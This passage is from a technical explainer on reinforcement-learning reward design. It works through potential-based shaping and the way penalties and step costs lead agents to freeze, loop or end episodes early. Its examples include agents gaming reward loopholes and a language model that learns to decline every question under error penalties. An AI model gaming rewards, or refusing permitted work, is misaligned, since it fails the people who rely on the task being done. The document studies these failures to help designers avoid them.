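| 3 | 9.50 | 0 | −0.93 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 0 | −0.98 |

Every correct move gives 0 and every mistake gives an immediate loss. The agent only has to look one move ahead, whereas in the original corridor it had to look five moves ahead. (The 0.84 in cell 1 is the same 0.84 that a two-move delay cost the agent when it considered another lap.)

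But a designer who already had this table would not need to train an agent. In practice, Φ is a guess at the table's values, and shaping helps to the extent that the guess is good.

### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

This comparison with a guess is exact for one large class of learners. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. After every move, the algorithm shifts one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. It proves that if the two learners have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts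 at every step.

We can check this in the corridor with Φ = 1 on the marker. Suppose the shaped learner's table starts at 0 and the agent steps from cell 0 onto the marker. The shaped learner receives 0.95, so its estimate for that move was too low by 0.95. The unshaped learner receives nothing, but its table already gives the marker a value of 1, which is worth 0.95 one step earlier, so its estimate was also too low by 0.95. On the next move, the shaped learner receives −1, while the unshaped learner receives nothing from a marker it had valued at 1. Both lower their estimates by the same amount.

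The two tables still differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state. Almost all the common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' values, including taking the best-looking action and occasionally trying a random one. The two learners therefore behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that if the states fit in a table, the designer might as well fill in the starting values and leave the reward alone. The result also holds for several related algorithms, such as Sarsa. Shaping may still be useful for tasks with continuous states, where there is no table to fill in.

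This equivalence explains why potential-based shaping is safe. The designer sets a starting estimate of each state's value, and the agent can correct it through experience. A poor potential can still slow learning, because correcting the estimates takes time. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when an agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time before it first succeeds grow exponentially with the size of the task. In environments without randomness, starting values that are too high keep this time polynomial, because each place the agent tries turns out worse than expected and it moves on to places it hasn't tried.

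### The potential must be zero when the episode ends

The term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which remains after the cancellation, depends on the state in which the episode ends. The agent can influence which state that is, so shaping can change the optimal policy if the final state's potential is not zero.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with a single decision. One action leads to a goal with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The other leads to a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second goal is better, but without discounting the shaped agent compares 1,000 with 110 and goes to the first. If both goals have a potential of zero, the agent compares 0 with 100 and goes to the second.

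This rule is easy to confuse with the one in Grześ's earlier thesis, which gave no added reward for the move into the goal. The added reward for that move has to subtract the potential of the state the agent leaves. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to finish from whichever neighbouring state has the highest potential.

With a time limit, looping in the corridor can again give a higher return than reaching the goal. Suppose γ is 1, the marker has a potential of 20, and the episode stops after 99 moves. An agent that steps on and off the marker is standing on it at move 99. The episode stops before the agent can step off and lose its last bonus of 20, so its return is 20, compared with 10 for reaching the goal. The remedy is to treat the potential as zero when the episode stops, whether the agent has succeeded, failed or run out of time.

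The condition is easy to overlook. In *PhysEDA*, Yang (2026) trained an agent to place capacitors, small components that steady a chip's power supply. The simulator gives a score only once all of them are in place. Yang's potential is higher when capacitors are near the point where the supply is tested and lower when they are bunched together. On a 25 × 25 grid, adding the shaping improved the average score from −15.70 to −17.40 (lower is better). As Yang notes, the added rewards sum to an amount that depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the finished layout, which the agent chooses, so the sum is the same for every layout only if finished layouts have a potential of zero. Yang leaves out this condition and concludes that any potential leaves the optimum unchanged.

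### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 proof also assumes that a state's potential stays the same. Designers often want to revise it as the agent learns more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that they can, if each potential carries the time at which the agent visits the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

When the agent leaves a state, the shaping reward must subtract the potential the state had when the agent arrived, even if the designer has revised it since. Suppose the marker's potential is 1 when the agent enters and falls to 0.5 before the agent leaves. The agent receives 0.95 on entering and should lose 1 on leaving. A program that recomputes both potentials from the latest version of Φ would subtract only 0.5, and the agent would keep a discounted gain of about 0.48.

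For some potentials, this mistake recreates the loop. For example, a potential might measure how long ago the agent last visited a state, to encourage it to go somewhere new. This potential is high when the agent arrives and then immediately drops to zero, so a program that uses the potential's latest value adds a bonus on every return and never subtracts it.

Potential-based shaping also preserves the Nash equilibria when several agents learn together. These are combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The condition on final states still applies. Grześ describes a game in which two agents earn 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Giving the final state for mismatched choices a large enough potential creates an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

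Wiewiora's equivalence also no longer holds. A potential that changes during training can't be replaced by a set of starting values, because it adds information the designer did not have at the start.

### The optimum is safe, but learning may be slower

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not whether or how soon a learner finds it.

Even the small potential on the marker can mislead an inexperienced agent. Suppose the agent has just stepped from the marker to cell 2 and lost 1 for leaving. Stepping back gives 0.95 and stepping on towards the goal gives 0, so it has an immediate reason to go back. It has to learn from experience that it will lose 1 on the move after it reaches the marker. A potential that rises steadily towards the goal avoids this problem, while one that rises away from the goal would mislead the agent in every cell. Walking to the goal is still the optimal policy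 under all three potentials.

In *RECREG*, a safety study, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) show how badly training can go. They trained agents on a 15 × 15 grid to reach coloured cells, each worth 1, while obeying a rule about what to do after entering certain other cells. A state machine with 22 states tracked how close the agent was to breaking the rule. One method they tested was ordinary Q-learning with a penalty for breaking the rule, multiplied by 10 and subtracted from the reward. They then added a potential-based term to the penalty, which raised it when the agent moved closer to a violation and lowered it when the agent moved away.

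With this potential, Q-learning became unstable and collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. The paper's own method, RECREG, learns safety and the task separately and overrides actions that look too risky. RECREG became only slightly unstable with the same potential, but it also settled on a suboptimal policy.

The potential had the form the theorem requires. If it was also zero at the end of each episode, Wiewiora's result implies that this table-based learner in effect started with bad values and did not recover from them during training. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the failure to the difficulty of tuning methods that subtract penalties from rewards, where small changes in the cost can upset the balance between safety and the task.

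A second potential, based on the number of steps needed to return the state machine to its starting point, improved Q-learning's safety and task performance and made RECREG converge to the optimal policy. As written, this potential is infinite once the agent has broken the rule, and infinite terms do not cancel, so the theorem's guarantee does not explain why this potential worked and the other failed. The experiment covers only one grid and one rule, but it shows that a designer has to test a potential even when its form is correct.

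The designer can also reduce the shaping reward as training goes on. Yang did this in the chip-design project because a large shaping reward can outweigh the task's own reward and slow learning, even when it doesn't change the optimal policy.

### Comparison with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot

Robotics researchers mostly use ordinary shaping, which gives the agent the value of Φ itself at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared this with potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot learning to walk. Suppose Φ measures how upright the robot is, from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.99. Under ordinary shaping, a robot that stands up and stays up receives 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 100. Under potential-based shaping, it receives 0.99 for standing up and then loses 0.01 at every step it stays up, for a discounted return of zero.

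Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally in this comparison, but the results depended much less on the size of the added rewards, which made them easier to tune. The arithmetic above suggests why. Multiplying an ordinary reward for uprightness by ten may make standing still worth more than walking, while multiplying a potential by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies.

This also means a potential can't express a designer's preference for a robot that stays upright even if it walks more slowly. That preference has to go into the task's own reward.

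### Making novelty bonuses safe

The original theorem does not cover novelty bonuses, because they depend on everything the agent has seen so far, not only its current state. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) proved in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that these bonuses can still be made safe. Their basic method, the same repair described earlier for ordinary bonuses, subtracts all of the episode's bonuses from the agent's reward on the last step. They showed that this is a form of potential-based shaping. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Most novelty bonuses meet this condition, including those based on prediction error.

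A bonus can help even though it is always subtracted later, because the agent is slow to connect the subtraction with the bonuses that caused it. Forbes and colleagues put the subtraction at the end for this reason, so that the agent follows the bonuses early in training and learns only later that they cancel out. Designers usually try to shorten the delay between an action and its consequences, but here the delay is useful.

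The method can require a large final penalty. A bonus of 1 received 100 steps before the end of an episode requires a final penalty of 2.7 at γ = 0.99 and 169 at γ = 0.95. An agent that receives such penalties may first learn that the places where episodes end are bad, and these are often the places it needs to reach in a task that requires exploration. Forbes and colleagues therefore offer a second version that subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the bonuses and the final penalty both average zero.

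They also generalize the method so that the designer can choose when to subtract each bonus, as long as it is subtracted in full and never before the agent receives it. The options range from subtracting each bonus immediately, which is safe but has no effect, to subtracting them all on the last step. They tested the methods on two small tasks, finding a key to open a door and walking past a cliff. The methods kept agents from settling on poor policies and in some cases sped up training. Some of the intermediate schedules did better than both the original bonus and the version that subtracts everything at the end.

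An earlier attempt shows that such conversions need careful proof. In 2015, researchers published a method for turning any added reward into a potential that the agent learns during training. Forbes and colleagues recount that a later study found the method preserved the best first action of an episode but not necessarily the best actions after that. The later study instead gradually reduced the added reward to zero during training, which restores the original optimum only by removing the guidance.

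### Learned potentials

The ideal potential is the return an optimal agent would get, so one approach is to learn it. The agent's own estimates of future return, predictions from human demonstrations, or scores from a language model can serve as Φ. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training, some of them potential-based.

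The guarantee for these methods can fail in the many modern training systems that store past moves and learn from each of them repeatedly. If the system mixes rewards computed with an old potential and rewards computed with a newer one, the terms no longer cancel. The designer can avoid this by storing the potential the agent saw on arrival and departure, or by recomputing the added rewards for the whole store with a single version of Φ.

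Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the theorem to help train agents that perform well even if the reward function is slightly wrong. The usual method trains the agent against an adversary, a second program that searches a range of plausible reward functions for the one on which the agent does worst. But many of those reward functions differ only by a potential-based term, so they rank all policies identically. Suppose two actions lead from the same state to the same next state. Only the difference between their rewards affects the choice, so an adversary that changes the rewards from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.9 leaves the agent with the same problem.

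Liu and colleagues therefore learn one representative for each group of equivalent reward functions. They proved that searching only the representatives leaves the worst-case result unchanged. In their experiments, compared with agents trained with earlier methods, agents trained this way earned higher returns, reached good performance in fewer steps, and lost less when they altered the reward.

When a potential is learned while it guides the agent, the remaining difficulty is choosing how fast it should adapt. A potential that adapts quickly gives the agent new information sooner, but it also changes the rewards the agent is learning from. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the rate of adaptation and the stability of learning as unresolved.

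## How penalties lead an agent to do nothing

Penalties can teach an agent to stop acting when at least one of its options avoids the penalties. That option is usually standing still, because designers tend to penalize things that go wrong, such as collisions, falls and broken objects, and an agent that does nothing avoids nearly all of them. A policy of doing nothing learned this way is an inaction trap.

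### When trying is worth less than doing nothing

Suppose an agent can attempt a task or decline it. Success gives 10, failure gives −20 and declining gives 0. If the agent fails with probability f, an attempt is worth on average

10(1 − f) − 20f = 10 − 30f

An agent that fails 10% of the time can expect +7 from each attempt, while a beginner that fails 60% of the time can expect −8. An agent breaks even if it fails one third of the time.

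If training can bring the failure rate down to 10%, the optimal policy is to attempt the task. But a learning algorithm compares attempting with declining using the agent's current results, and an untrained agent scores 8 points higher by declining. The algorithm therefore makes attempts rarer, and the agent stops attempting the task before it learns to do it well. The reward function ranks the policies correctly here, but the algorithm doesn't reach the optimal one. If training could never bring the failure rate below a third, declining would be the optimal policy, and the designer would have to change the rewards.

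If success adds S to the reward and failure subtracts F, declining is better once the failure rate exceeds S/(S + F). Multiplying both S and F by ten leaves this break-even rate unchanged, but raising F alone lowers it.

| Cost of a failure, when success gives 10 | Failure rate above which declining is better |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

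A small penalty on each move can have the same effect. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also wait, and the designer subtracts 1 for every move but nothing for waiting. Walking straight to the goal now gives a return of 3.6 and waiting forever gives 0, so walking is still optimal. But an agent that moves at random takes 30 moves on average, and its expected return is −9.8. For any penalty between 0.26 and 1.80, the optimal policy is to walk to the goal, but an untrained agent that moves at random would get a higher expected return by waiting.

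As with bonuses, the designer has to compare returns to tell whether the learner is stuck or the reward is bad. In a classroom exercise in *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), students set the reward for falling into a pit to +5, and the agent ended up in a pit in all ten runs. But the optimal policy was to go to the goal, which had a return of 6.38 from the starting state, compared with about 4 for falling into a pit.

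Penalties can also lead language models to do nothing. In simulations, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) found that a model penalized for errors could end up declining every question.

### Why the agent does not discover its mistake

An agent that stops trying stops collecting results, so it gets no evidence that could raise its low estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They were writing about people and organizations, and showed that a learner that repeats whatever has worked so far will avoid risky and unfamiliar options even if it isn't risk-averse by temperament.

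This happens because the agent corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. If it overestimates an option, it tries that option more often, and the results bring the estimate down. If it underestimates an option, it tries that option less often or not at all, so the estimate stays low.

Even a skilled agent can get stuck this way. Suppose an agent has a fixed failure rate f of 10%, so that each attempt is worth +7 on average. It tracks the average of its results and stops for good if that average falls below 0. The chance that it eventually stops is 2f/(1 − f), or 22%. Most of this risk comes from the first two attempts, because there is a 19% chance that at least one of them fails, and a single failure that early makes the agent stop. With a failure rate of 20%, an attempt is still worth +4, but the agent stops half the time. At 30%, an attempt is worth +1 and the agent stops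 86% of the time.

A beginner also needs attempts for practice, not just for evidence. Suppose its failure rate starts at 60% and falls by one percentage point with each attempt. It needs 27 attempts to get below one third, during which it can expect to lose about 111 points. An agent that usually takes the best-looking option and tries the other option 5% of the time would need about 540 opportunities to make those 27 attempts. Until then, declining would keep looking better based on its results.

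Trying the option now and then does not remove the bias. Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner tends to underestimate an option if it chooses that option less often when the option looks worse. This holds even for most learners that update their beliefs by the rules of probability, because they too gather less evidence about options they rate poorly.

Learning more slowly does help. Denrell and March found that learners take more risks when they adapt slowly or imprecisely, or when they remember past results less reliably. If the skilled agent made ten attempts before judging them, the chance of a negative average would be only 1.3%. But an agent that fails 60% of the time and cannot improve would lose an expected 80 points by waiting that long. Denrell and March also note that a slow learner persists longer with options that really are bad.

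### When a cost on every step increases exploration

A small penalty can discourage inaction if it applies to every step, including steps on which the agent waits. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied how long an agent takes to find a goal when it starts with no knowledge of the task. They proved that penalizing the agent for every action keeps this time from growing exponentially with the size of the task. High starting values have the same effect.

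Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* describes a simple version of the method. Every estimate starts at 0, every action gives a reward of −1, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it prefers actions it has not tried.

In the corridor, with no discounting, suppose the agent first moves left from cell 0 and hits the wall. Its estimate for that move falls to −1, so it goes right next. Later, in any cell where it has tried only one direction, it takes the other. Even if it breaks every tie by going left, it reaches the goal on its 15th move, half as many as random wandering takes on average. Without the penalty, all its estimates would stay at 0, and breaking ties by going left would keep it pushing against the wall forever.

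The agent explores when waiting carries the same penalty of 1 as moving, but it would freeze if waiting carried no penalty. Its estimate for waiting would stay at 0, while its estimate for each move it had tried would fall to −1. It would stop for good no later than the first time it stood in a cell where it had tried both directions, even though walking to the goal would still earn it 10 − 5 = 5.

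In a task with n states, the agent needs at most on the order of n³ steps. Koenig and Simmons also constructed a task in which any method that starts without knowledge may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, which is about 21,000 for 50 states. So no other such method can have a better worst case in general, although one that builds a map as it goes can be much faster on some tasks. These results require that an action always has the same outcome in a given state and that every state can be reached from every other. They therefore apply only when the agent can always recover from a mistake, which excludes, for example, a robot that can fall down the stairs.

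*Reward function and initial values*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, gives the condition for exploration in a task with discounting. An agent that receives r on every step forever has a return of r/(1 − γ), which is −20 for a penalty of 1 per step at γ = 0.95. The agent explores if its initial estimates are above this return and keeps returning to familiar places if they are below it. In a maze test, agents with high initial estimates found the goal sooner but later took longer routes because they were still exploring.

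The same idea works for agents that estimate values with a neural network. In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) subtracted a constant from every reward. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 per step lowers the correct value of every action by 50, but a new network's estimates start near 0, so they are too high for actions the agent has not tried. In a maze with a single reward at the goal, subtracting the constant helped more than a bonus based on visit counts. It also improved exploration on average across four small navigation tasks and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

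In experiments, Sun and colleagues found a surprising problem with novelty bonuses. When everything is new to the agent, it receives a bonus everywhere, which amounts to adding a constant to every reward and makes untried actions look worse than familiar ones. Agents with an ordinary novelty bonus did worse than agents with none, but the bonus helped once the researchers subtracted enough from it that it was never positive. Deliberately adding a constant to every reward makes an agent cautious, which improved learning from a fixed set of recorded data, where the agent cannot test its guesses.

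Sun and colleagues had no theory for choosing the constant, although their results did not depend heavily on it. A penalty per step also helps by giving the agent a signal before it reaches the goal. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), a penalty of 1 per step was enough that exploration no longer held agents back in a harder version of MountainCar. With this penalty, returning the agent to the start at random moments made little difference, and doing it very often slightly harmed learning.

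### Experiments on the size of penalties

SafeLife is a set of puzzles in which an agent moves through a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. The agent can easily destroy patterns unrelated to its task. In Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained agents on three tasks with penalties of different sizes for such side effects.

The first task was to create new patterns. To compare the agents, the researchers gave each a score that combined its reward, its speed and its side effects:

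score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that stands still for 1,000 steps scores 0. Every trained agent scored below 0, whatever the penalty. The agents kept acting even though standing still would have given a better score, so this is not an example of freezing. The score weighs side effects so heavily that an agent with a reward of 1 that finished instantly would still score below 0 if its side effects exceeded 0.5. Larger penalties could reduce side effects, but only in agents that also earned less reward.

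Agents did freeze in the second task, removing patterns, which was easier. Small penalties made little difference to their performance or side effects. Above a penalty of about 0.35, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell almost to zero, because the agents had given up on the task. No penalty in between produced an agent that was both careful and effective, and side effects decreased only after performance had suffered. The change was probably so abrupt because an agent does best to make every attempt it can until the penalty makes an attempt worth less than nothing, at which point it does best to make none.

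In the third task, the agents had to find an exit. They could have avoided most of the damage by going through a region of robust patterns instead of a region of fragile ones. Larger penalties reduced side effects somewhat, but no penalty reliably taught the agents to choose the robust region.

Computer security is a different kind of test because doing nothing is not safe there. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) trained agents to defend a simulated company network. The original rewards were all penalties, from 0.1 for losing control of a minor machine to 10 for an attack on the most important server. Restoring a machine to its initial state carried a penalty of 1 because it interrupts people's work. The researchers changed the penalties in three ways, trained 15 agents for each version, and scored all of them with the original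 penalties over 100 steps.

| Small, medium and large penalties | Score against an attacker that knows the network | Score against an attacker that explores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1 and 10 (original) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| 0.01, 0.1 and 1 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| 1, 10 and 100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| 0.1, 10 and 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Dividing every penalty by ten cannot change which policy is optimal, so the fall from −17.0 to −43.7 must come from the learning process. Against the other attacker, agents with these small penalties eventually reached the same score as the rest but took longer. Bates and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak to learn from efficiently. The last row changes the relative sizes of the penalties, so that restoring a machine is penalized 100 times as heavily as losing a minor one, instead of ten times. That may have made agents too reluctant to restore machines,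 but the researchers did not test this explanation.

They also tried giving the agents a reward of 0.1 or 1 for each step that incurred no penalty. This changed the scores little, and it did not lead the agents to avoid scanning machines that might turn out to be compromised, which would have been a form of inaction. None of the agents froze, but they had little reason to, since the attacker keeps advancing when the defender does nothing.

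Bates and colleagues describe these early results as inconclusive. Two later studies compared penalties with rewards more directly. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents with five reward functions on networks of 2 to 50 machines, with 25 training runs for each setting. Whatever reward the agents had trained on, they judged them by how many machines the attacker controlled at any point in a step.

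| Reward on each step | Average number of compromised machines |
|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.0 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.7 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus charges for actions | 6.2 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.3 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.3 |

The worst of the five rewards gives only a rare penalty, when the attacker takes the whole network. As the agent improves, this seldom happens, so the penalty stops and the agent has nothing left to learn from. This reward also scores a network with 49 of its 50 machines compromised the same as a clean one, so even a perfect learner would have no reason to protect more than one machine.

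In a second simulator, agents rewarded for a clean network restored machines less often than agents penalized for restoring them. They also kept the attacker mostly on ordinary users' machines, where it could do the least damage. But the attacker disrupted the most important server more often against them, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. A designer who cared mainly about that server might prefer the penalties.

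The rewards for a clean network worked partly because every episode began with a clean network or close to one, so the agent received them from the start. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) tested a case where the agent received these rewards less often. The attacker moved last in each step, attacked 90% of the time, and faced a defender without decoys, so few steps ended with a clean network. With 50 machines, agents rewarded for a clean network scored −12.7, while agents penalized for each compromised machine scored −8.3. How well the clean-network reward worked depended on how often the agent received it.

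### Penalties that are too small

A designer who worries that the agent will freeze may make the penalties so small that the trained agent takes absurd risks. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars and found this problem was common. They obtained enough detail to calculate returns for nine of the reward functions.

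The check begins with two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose to leave the car parked, so that trip should have the higher return, but in seven of the nine functions the trip with the crash did.

A car that drives and crashes can score higher than one that stays parked if its rewards for progress add up to more than the penalty for the crash. In an example from Knox's slides, a car gains 1 on each of four steps and loses 1 when it crashes on the fifth, for a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0. One of the seven published reward functions gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed outweigh the penalty for a crash.

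A reward function can pass this check and still allow far too many crashes. To test for this, the designer adds a third trip, in which the car arrives safely, and calculates the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. Suppose a crash returns −50, staying parked returns 0 and arriving returns 10, which puts the three trips in the right order. A car that crashes on 10% of its trips still has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than it would get by staying parked. The indifference point is one in six, so an agent trained on these returns will choose to drive at any crash risk below that.

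Knox and colleagues convert the risk into a distance per crash to compare it with human driving. At a risk of one in six, the car completes five trips for every crash, and it crashes halfway through the sixth. If a trip is 10 kilometres long, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the functions was for a racing game, but these problems could hardly explain such a large gap.

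The crash risk at which a trained car is indifferent between driving and staying parked is also the risk above which a beginner learns to stay parked. If a safe trip returns 10 and a crash returns −50, that risk is one in six. To make a trained car refuse any risk above one in 100,000, the designer would need a crash penalty of about a million, and almost any beginner would then learn to stay parked. Some training programs also clip large rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, in which case a penalty of a million counts no more than a reward of 1.

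### Keeping a beginner from freezing

To keep penalties from leading an agent to do nothing, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty for collisions and raising it to its full size as the agent improves. When success gives 10, an agent that fails 60% of the time will keep trying if the penalty for failure is below 6.7. At a failure rate of 20%, that limit rises to 40, and at 1% it rises to 990. Because training ends with the full penalty, the final reward ranks policies as the designer intended.

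The penalty should depend on the agent's measured failure rate, because a fixed schedule could raise the penalty faster than a slow learner improves and make the agent stop acting. The sudden collapse in SafeLife's removal task suggests that this may happen with little warning. Knox and colleagues proposed this method but did not test it.

Demonstrations address the beginner's lack of skill. If an agent starts by imitating someone who fails only 10% of the time, its first attempts are already worth +7 on average, even with the full penalty of 20. Early bad luck would still cause an agent that gives up too readily to stop 22% of the time. Demonstrations also have to cover the situations where the agent is likely to fail, or it will lack the skill to handle them.

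In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found that language-model agents trained on a penalty alone collapsed to zero success in every run. Their method included demonstrations, kept a reward for completing the task, and added a small reward for following the rules. It phased out the added rewards and penalties once the agents reliably complied. These agents completed their tasks with very few violations. Results became unreliable when Li and Shi removed the demonstrations and the reward for following the rules together, so the experiment does not show how much the demonstrations alone contributed.

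Penalizing inaction, the most obvious remedy, also makes the trained agent less careful. In the opening example, a beginner that fails 60% of the time averages −8 per attempt, so the penalty for declining would have to exceed 8. With a penalty of 9, the break-even failure rate rises from 33% to 63%. After training, the agent would still attempt a task that it expected to fail half the time, because an average loss of 5 is better than a certain loss of 9. For the car with returns of −50, 0 and 10, a penalty of 10 for staying parked would raise the acceptable crash risk from one in six to one in three.

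A temporary penalty avoids this problem if the designer removes it once the agent is skilled, but until then the agent may learn to move without making progress. In the corridor, if waiting carries a penalty of 1 and moving carries none, an agent that has not found the goal can avoid the penalty by pacing between two cells. Li and Shi advise designers to penalize specific bad actions rather than a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. Penalizing every time step, as Koenig and Simmons did, removes the advantage of both pacing and waiting, provided the agent cannot escape the penalty by ending the episode.

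## Constant costs and bonuses when the agent can end the episode

A penalty on every step, as in Koenig and Simmons's method, removes the advantage of waiting. But in many tasks the agent can end the episode by reaching a goal, falling over or driving off the road, and any of these also stops the penalty. A bonus on every step gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, because it stops receiving the bonus when the episode ends.

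### What a constant adds to the return

If a designer adds a constant c to every reward, the undiscounted return of an episode with T steps rises by c × T. When every episode has the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same in a task that never ends, where the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's discounted return. Knox gives the general condition for preserving the ranking, which is that all possible continuations from any given state must have the same length. Tasks that end at a goal or a failure don't meet this condition.

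Suppose a goal with a reward of 10 is 15 steps away, and a pit with a penalty of 3 is one step away. Reaching either one ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. Without discounting, the returns are as follows.

| Added to every step | Goal on step 15 | Pit on step 1 | Goal on step 100 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −4 | −90 | −100 |
| 0 | 10 | −3 | 10 | 0 |
| +1 | 25 | −2 | 110 | 100 |

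With a cost of 1 per step, the best policy is to jump into the pit. With a bonus of 1 per step, the best policy is to wait next to the goal and step in at the last moment. With neither, the agent goes to the goal but has no reason to hurry, which is why designers add a step cost.

Walking to the goal takes 14 more steps than jumping into the pit, so its total step cost is 14 higher, but the goal is worth only 13 more than the pit. The goal would be the better choice if the cost per step were below 13/14 (about 0.93) or if the goal were two steps closer. A step cost that works on a small map can therefore fail on a slightly larger one.

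A step cost is safe if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. Knox recommends a reward of −1 per step for such tasks because the return is then minus the time taken.

### Ending early to escape a cost

An agent early in training has more reason to jump into the pit than a skilled one. If it takes 60 steps to reach the goal at a penalty of 1 per step, its return is −50, and jumping would be worse only if the pit's penalty were more than 49. At a penalty of 0.5 per step, walking directly to the goal returns 2.5 and jumping returns −3.5, so the reward function ranks the two policies correctly. But an agent that takes 60 steps gets −20 for reaching the goal, so it may still learn to jump.

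Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tested agents in a simulated street scene called Sidewalk. The agent has up to 150 steps to reach a goal, and walking into the street ends the episode without a penalty. One method they tested, from earlier work, was supposed to keep the agent away from danger by subtracting reward when its view resembled a stored image of danger. Instead, it subtracted reward at every step, about 0.5 on average. Episodes with this penalty lasted 61 steps on average, compared with 115 for agents without it.

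The agents almost never reached the goal, so success does not explain their shorter episodes. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the penalty in effect punished agents for continuing, which made ending the episode the best choice. Their method compares short sequences of views and subtracts reward only when the match is close enough. With it, agents lasted between 108 and 135 steps on average, depending on the match threshold. They still hardly ever reached the goal, so the method avoided early endings without solving the task.

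Burda and colleagues note that an agent with negative rewards will try to end an Atari game as quickly as possible. Conversely, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for it to get a high score in Breakout. The player in that game keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks, so a longer game brings more points.

### The alive bonus in walking robots

A simulated robot learning to walk usually loses reward for wasted effort or jerky movement, and a fall ends the episode. Early in training, the robot makes little progress, so its reward is mostly these penalties, and falling over at once would end them. Designers therefore add an "alive bonus" for every step the robot stays up. If the penalties average 0.3 per step, a bonus of 1 turns each upright step from a loss of 0.3 into a gain of 0.7. For example, *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots on human motion,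 includes a constant survival reward to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

A large bonus makes standing still attractive. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes this in Humanoid, a standard test task with a bonus of 5 per step. A robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps collects 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing. The researchers trained policies by trying random changes to their parameters and moving towards the changes that scored better, and this search found policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps.

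Standing still was probably a local optimum. A robot that walks well can score more than 6,000, but it has to risk falling to learn to walk, and with the bonus, an early fall loses it thousands of points. The researchers subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final scoring, and their best versions then scored more than 6,000.

The researchers suggest that the tasks' designers probably included the bonus to help train policies that choose actions partly at random, because the randomness keeps the robot moving. The search used policies without that randomness, so the robot could stand perfectly still.

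### Imitation learners and the sign of the reward

A reward formula can contain an alive bonus that nobody intended. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given move came from the expert and not from the agent. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D) and log D. Both give more reward for a higher D, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive. At D = 0.5, the first gives 0.69 per step and the second gives −0.69.

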